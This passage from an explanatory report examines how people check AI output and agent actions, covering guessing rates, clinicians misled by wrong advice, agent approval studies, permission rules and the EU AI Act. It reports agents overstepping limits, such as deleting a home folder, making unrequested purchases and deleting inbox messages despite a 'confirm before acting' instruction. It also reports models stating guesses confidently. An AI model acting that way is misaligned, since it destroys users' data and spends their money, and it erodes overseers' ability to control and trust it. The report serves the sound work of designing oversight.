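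The evidence that the danger was foreseeable is stronger for Autopilot. In 2017 the NTSB publicly identified the dangers of using it on roads with crossing traffic and of weak checks on drivers' attention, and the Delray Beach crash repeated the pattern 18 months later. Pedestrians had long crossed roads away from crosswalks before Uber's 2018 crash, and psychologists had documented since the 1940s that people's attention declines during long periods of monitoring. Uber couldn't have foreseen the place or the date, but it could have staged the situation on a test track.

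The risk of a second MAX crash was apparent before it happened, so hindsight is a poor defence. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the faulty sensor, the repeated nose-down movements and the heavy control column. The directive left the software unchanged and told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. Airlines kept flying the aircraft for four more months on the assumption that the next crew would recognise the fault in time.

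## People who check the work of AI models and agents

The developers of a general-purpose AI model can't know which tasks it will do, because its users choose them. The same model may write a wedding speech for one person and a dosing schedule for the next. Boeing, by contrast, knew that MCAS would help fly aircraft, and Uber knew that its software would drive cars. Nobody can list the full operational design domain (ODD) of a general-purpose model, so nobody can check that its margin is positive throughout. Ability profiles can give a rough margin for a type of task, but few people rate the difficulty of a request before they type it.

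Developers and employers usually rely on a person to catch an AI model's errors. A doctor reads a model's diagnosis before acting on it, or a programmer approves the actions of an *agent*, an AI model that uses tools to run commands, send messages or buy things. That person is often the last safeguard, so the design has to allow for the errors people make when they check.

### Fluent guesses

A colleague who is unsure of a fact may hesitate or admit it, but an AI model can state a guess as fluently and confidently as a correct answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that this fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested the idea directly.

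The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) poses factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to get right. It is the share of these that the model answers wrongly, as opposed to declining or giving a partial answer. The firm published these rates in October and November 2026:

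| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can be very accurate and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

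The share of answers that are wrong matters more to a checker than the guessing rate. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong leaves its user to find 12 unmarked errors among 91 answers. Another model might get only 60 right and 2 wrong, and decline the other 38. Its user has more work to do but knows which 38 questions still need answers. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and declining to answer is one way to do that. The test is deliberately hard, so these figures overstate how often the models are wrong about everyday facts.

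### Checking takes time

Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write. A model drafts it in two minutes, but checking every figure and source takes another 45. Checking therefore reduces the time saved from 58 minutes to 13. If most drafts are sound, a user who skips the check will usually face no consequences.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. In another study it cites, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Both studies used older tools, so the times may have changed, but the second suggests that people can badly misjudge how AI tools affect their speed.

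*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. They are therefore likely to check its work less when errors are harder to find.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Experimenters can measure how well professionals check advice by making some of it deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

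Flawed advice had a smaller effect in the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, where it lowered scores by 14 points. But the physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% did. If the errors affected only those who looked, their scores fell by about 20 points.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced participants' accuracy to significantly below baseline.

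Several experiments have tried to help people check AI output by changing what they see. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not add errors to the advice because GPT-4 already made enough.

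| Format | Advice correct | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

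Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They seem to have done better mainly because their advice was right more often and they were somewhat more willing to follow correct advice. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

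The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other options. A designer might have expected the opposite, since doctors are trained to compare several possible diagnoses.

Citations also have mixed effects. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. But when only the model was right, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34% if they thought none did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another experiment, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations.

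The best result so far comes from warning people about the particular case. Qazi and colleagues tested a traffic-light signal that showed physicians where to check more carefully, but physicians also saw a general accuracy figure, and the trial can't separate the two effects. An explanation from the model that made the error is weaker protection, because it may contain the same error.

### Does the checker add anything?

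A doctor using an AI model often does better than a doctor alone but no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* summarises two randomised trials, one of patient management and one of diagnosis, in which the combination did not necessarily beat the model alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

Chanda and colleagues' counts show how this happens. The model was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. In 31 decisions, a physician kept a right answer although the model was wrong, but in about twice as many (61), a physician who had started with a wrong answer did not adopt the model's right one.

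The experiments used written exam questions with a single best answer. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask a question the model omitted and notice that the record belongs to someone else. The experiments provide little evidence about whether hospitals should remove the doctor, but they undermine the assumption that a person's approval always makes an AI model's answer more reliable.

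### Approving what an agent does

An agent's errors take effect as soon as it acts, so many agents ask for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Planted faults are a better test, and Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

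| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found.

Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' successes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

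Anthropic sells the product and had reason to want this result. The testers were working on an unfamiliar project with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose files were at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a programmer could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

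People check some requests much more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for permission. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A request to run a command may require technical knowledge to understand, and it arrives in the middle of other work.

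Programmers also treat an agent's actions differently from its code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval requests, but the result doesn't support the idea that awareness makes people careful.

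With experience, users tend to stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. Resilient Cyber reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be a sensible way to divide attention for someone who can recognize problems, but an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

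### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many permission requests by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

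One group of users approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | User's own rules |
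|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted, and then they usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference.

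Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a traveller might want a lounge pass. Nobody was spending their own money, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people will give requests more attention when there are fewer of them. The second group saw just over half as many requests as the first and blocked no more of the unrequested actions.

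### An agent that can delete files and send payments

Suppose a small company wants an agent to file invoices and pay suppliers. The company could first test the agent on last year's invoices, without access to the bank, and compare the payments it proposes with the correct ones. The company would still have to plan for errors in cases that last year's invoices didn't include.

Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions a year, including 1,000 deletions, of which 40 are wrong, and 200 payments, of which five are wrong. The figures in this example are invented unless a source is named.

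An owner who had to approve every step would spend 44 hours a year on approvals at the pace of Yan's participants, about eight seconds per decision. If the owner caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 39 of the 45 wrong actions would go ahead. Spending a full minute on each request might catch more, but would take 333 hours a year.

The requests may also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On the command line, that character also stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead. Someone who saw only the command could easily have approved it.

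The company limits the agent's access to one working folder and lets it pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to €500 at a time and €5,000 a month. Suppose this blocks 15 of the wrong deletions and three of the wrong payments. The other 27 wrong actions still go ahead, but the limits cap the loss from any payment, however inattentive the owner is.

The computer's operating system and the bank should enforce these limits, because an instruction to the agent is much weaker. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it still started deleting messages from her inbox. Having an AI model decide which tools a rule covers is also imperfect. When Yan simulated "never" rules this way, 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked got through.

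Limits can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 42% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the damage reached beyond the agent's project, but confining agents to their projects would block access to files they often need from elsewhere. Users will be tempted to switch off limits that are too tight.

*Reversible actions.* Deleted files go to a recycle bin for 30 days. If someone notices and restores 20 of the remaining 25 wrongly deleted files, the other five deletions have a lasting effect. Among the reports with a known outcome, Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harm could not be fully reversed, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair.

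They also built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command has changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still accept or reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to respond to fewer requests.

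Payments are harder to reverse. The company can hold them until the evening, but that helps only if someone looks at the queue. Nobody can take back a password that has leaked, so the agent should never have access to passwords it doesn't need.

The company sometimes has to pay a new supplier or a large bill. These payments are the riskiest steps, and instead of blocking them, the company can send them to the owner for review. That might mean 50 requests a year, including the three wrong payments that the limits would have stopped. If the owner catches two of those three, one would still go through.

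| Design | Requests per year | Wrong actions with a lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | 20,000 | 39 |
| Limits on access | 0 | 27 |
| Limits and a recycle bin | 0 | 7 |
| Limits, a recycle bin and review of exceptions | 50 | 8 |

Adding the review lets one more error through than strict limits do, but it allows the agent to handle the exceptional payments. If the owner were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about 10 errors would get through, still far below 39. The design still works with a poor checker because most of its protection doesn't depend on the checker.

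The owner will probably judge requests better if each one describes its consequence, such as "pay €4,200 to a bank account that has never appeared on this supplier's invoices". An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets auto mode handle his coding but approves each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's work. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

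Developers seem to want this combination. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible.

### What the person is there to do

Laws often require a human in the loop without specifying what that person should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count over forty government policies in the United States that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. They argue that policymakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" of seeing that an algorithm is bad at something, such as handling unusual cases, and adding a person who is supposed to be good at it. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

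Combining a person with an AI model can create weaknesses that neither had alone, and may not bring the strengths of both. A doctor who would have made the right diagnosis may abandon it after reading the model's answer, and a software company may leave out a safeguard because it expects the user to catch the error. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the technology, the person and the organisation around them. They point to the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples to follow.

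They also want lawmakers to state what the person is for. The person may be there to correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, justify a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, take responsibility, slow a process down, or mainly to preserve a job. These roles need different designs. A person who corrects errors, for example, needs time, information and the power to say no. If a company gives its checker 20,000 requests but none of these, the checker can do little except take the blame.

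Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether a given decision needs a human. There are good reasons to keep one, though none requires a person to approve every command. Users know what they want better than the agent does, as their rejection of 39% of plans suggests. People can notice facts the model was never given. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want to argue with a person who can change the decision, even if the model is more accurate on average.

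### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft as an example of how not to regulate. Article 14 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

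The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*. It is easy to foresee that a hiring manager might accept every ranking without reading the applications. The definition is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

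Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The evidence supports that objection, since training in the critical use of AI did not stop flawed advice from lowering the scores of the physicians in Pakistan.

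A more concrete provision covers certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation makes sense because a second checker who knows the first one's answer may just repeat it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Data Protection Report, 2026). A separate duty already requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

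Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the company with the invoice agent, since paying suppliers isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act. The company's owner would then have to decide on the spending limits, the recycle bin and the list of exceptions without a legal requirement to have them.
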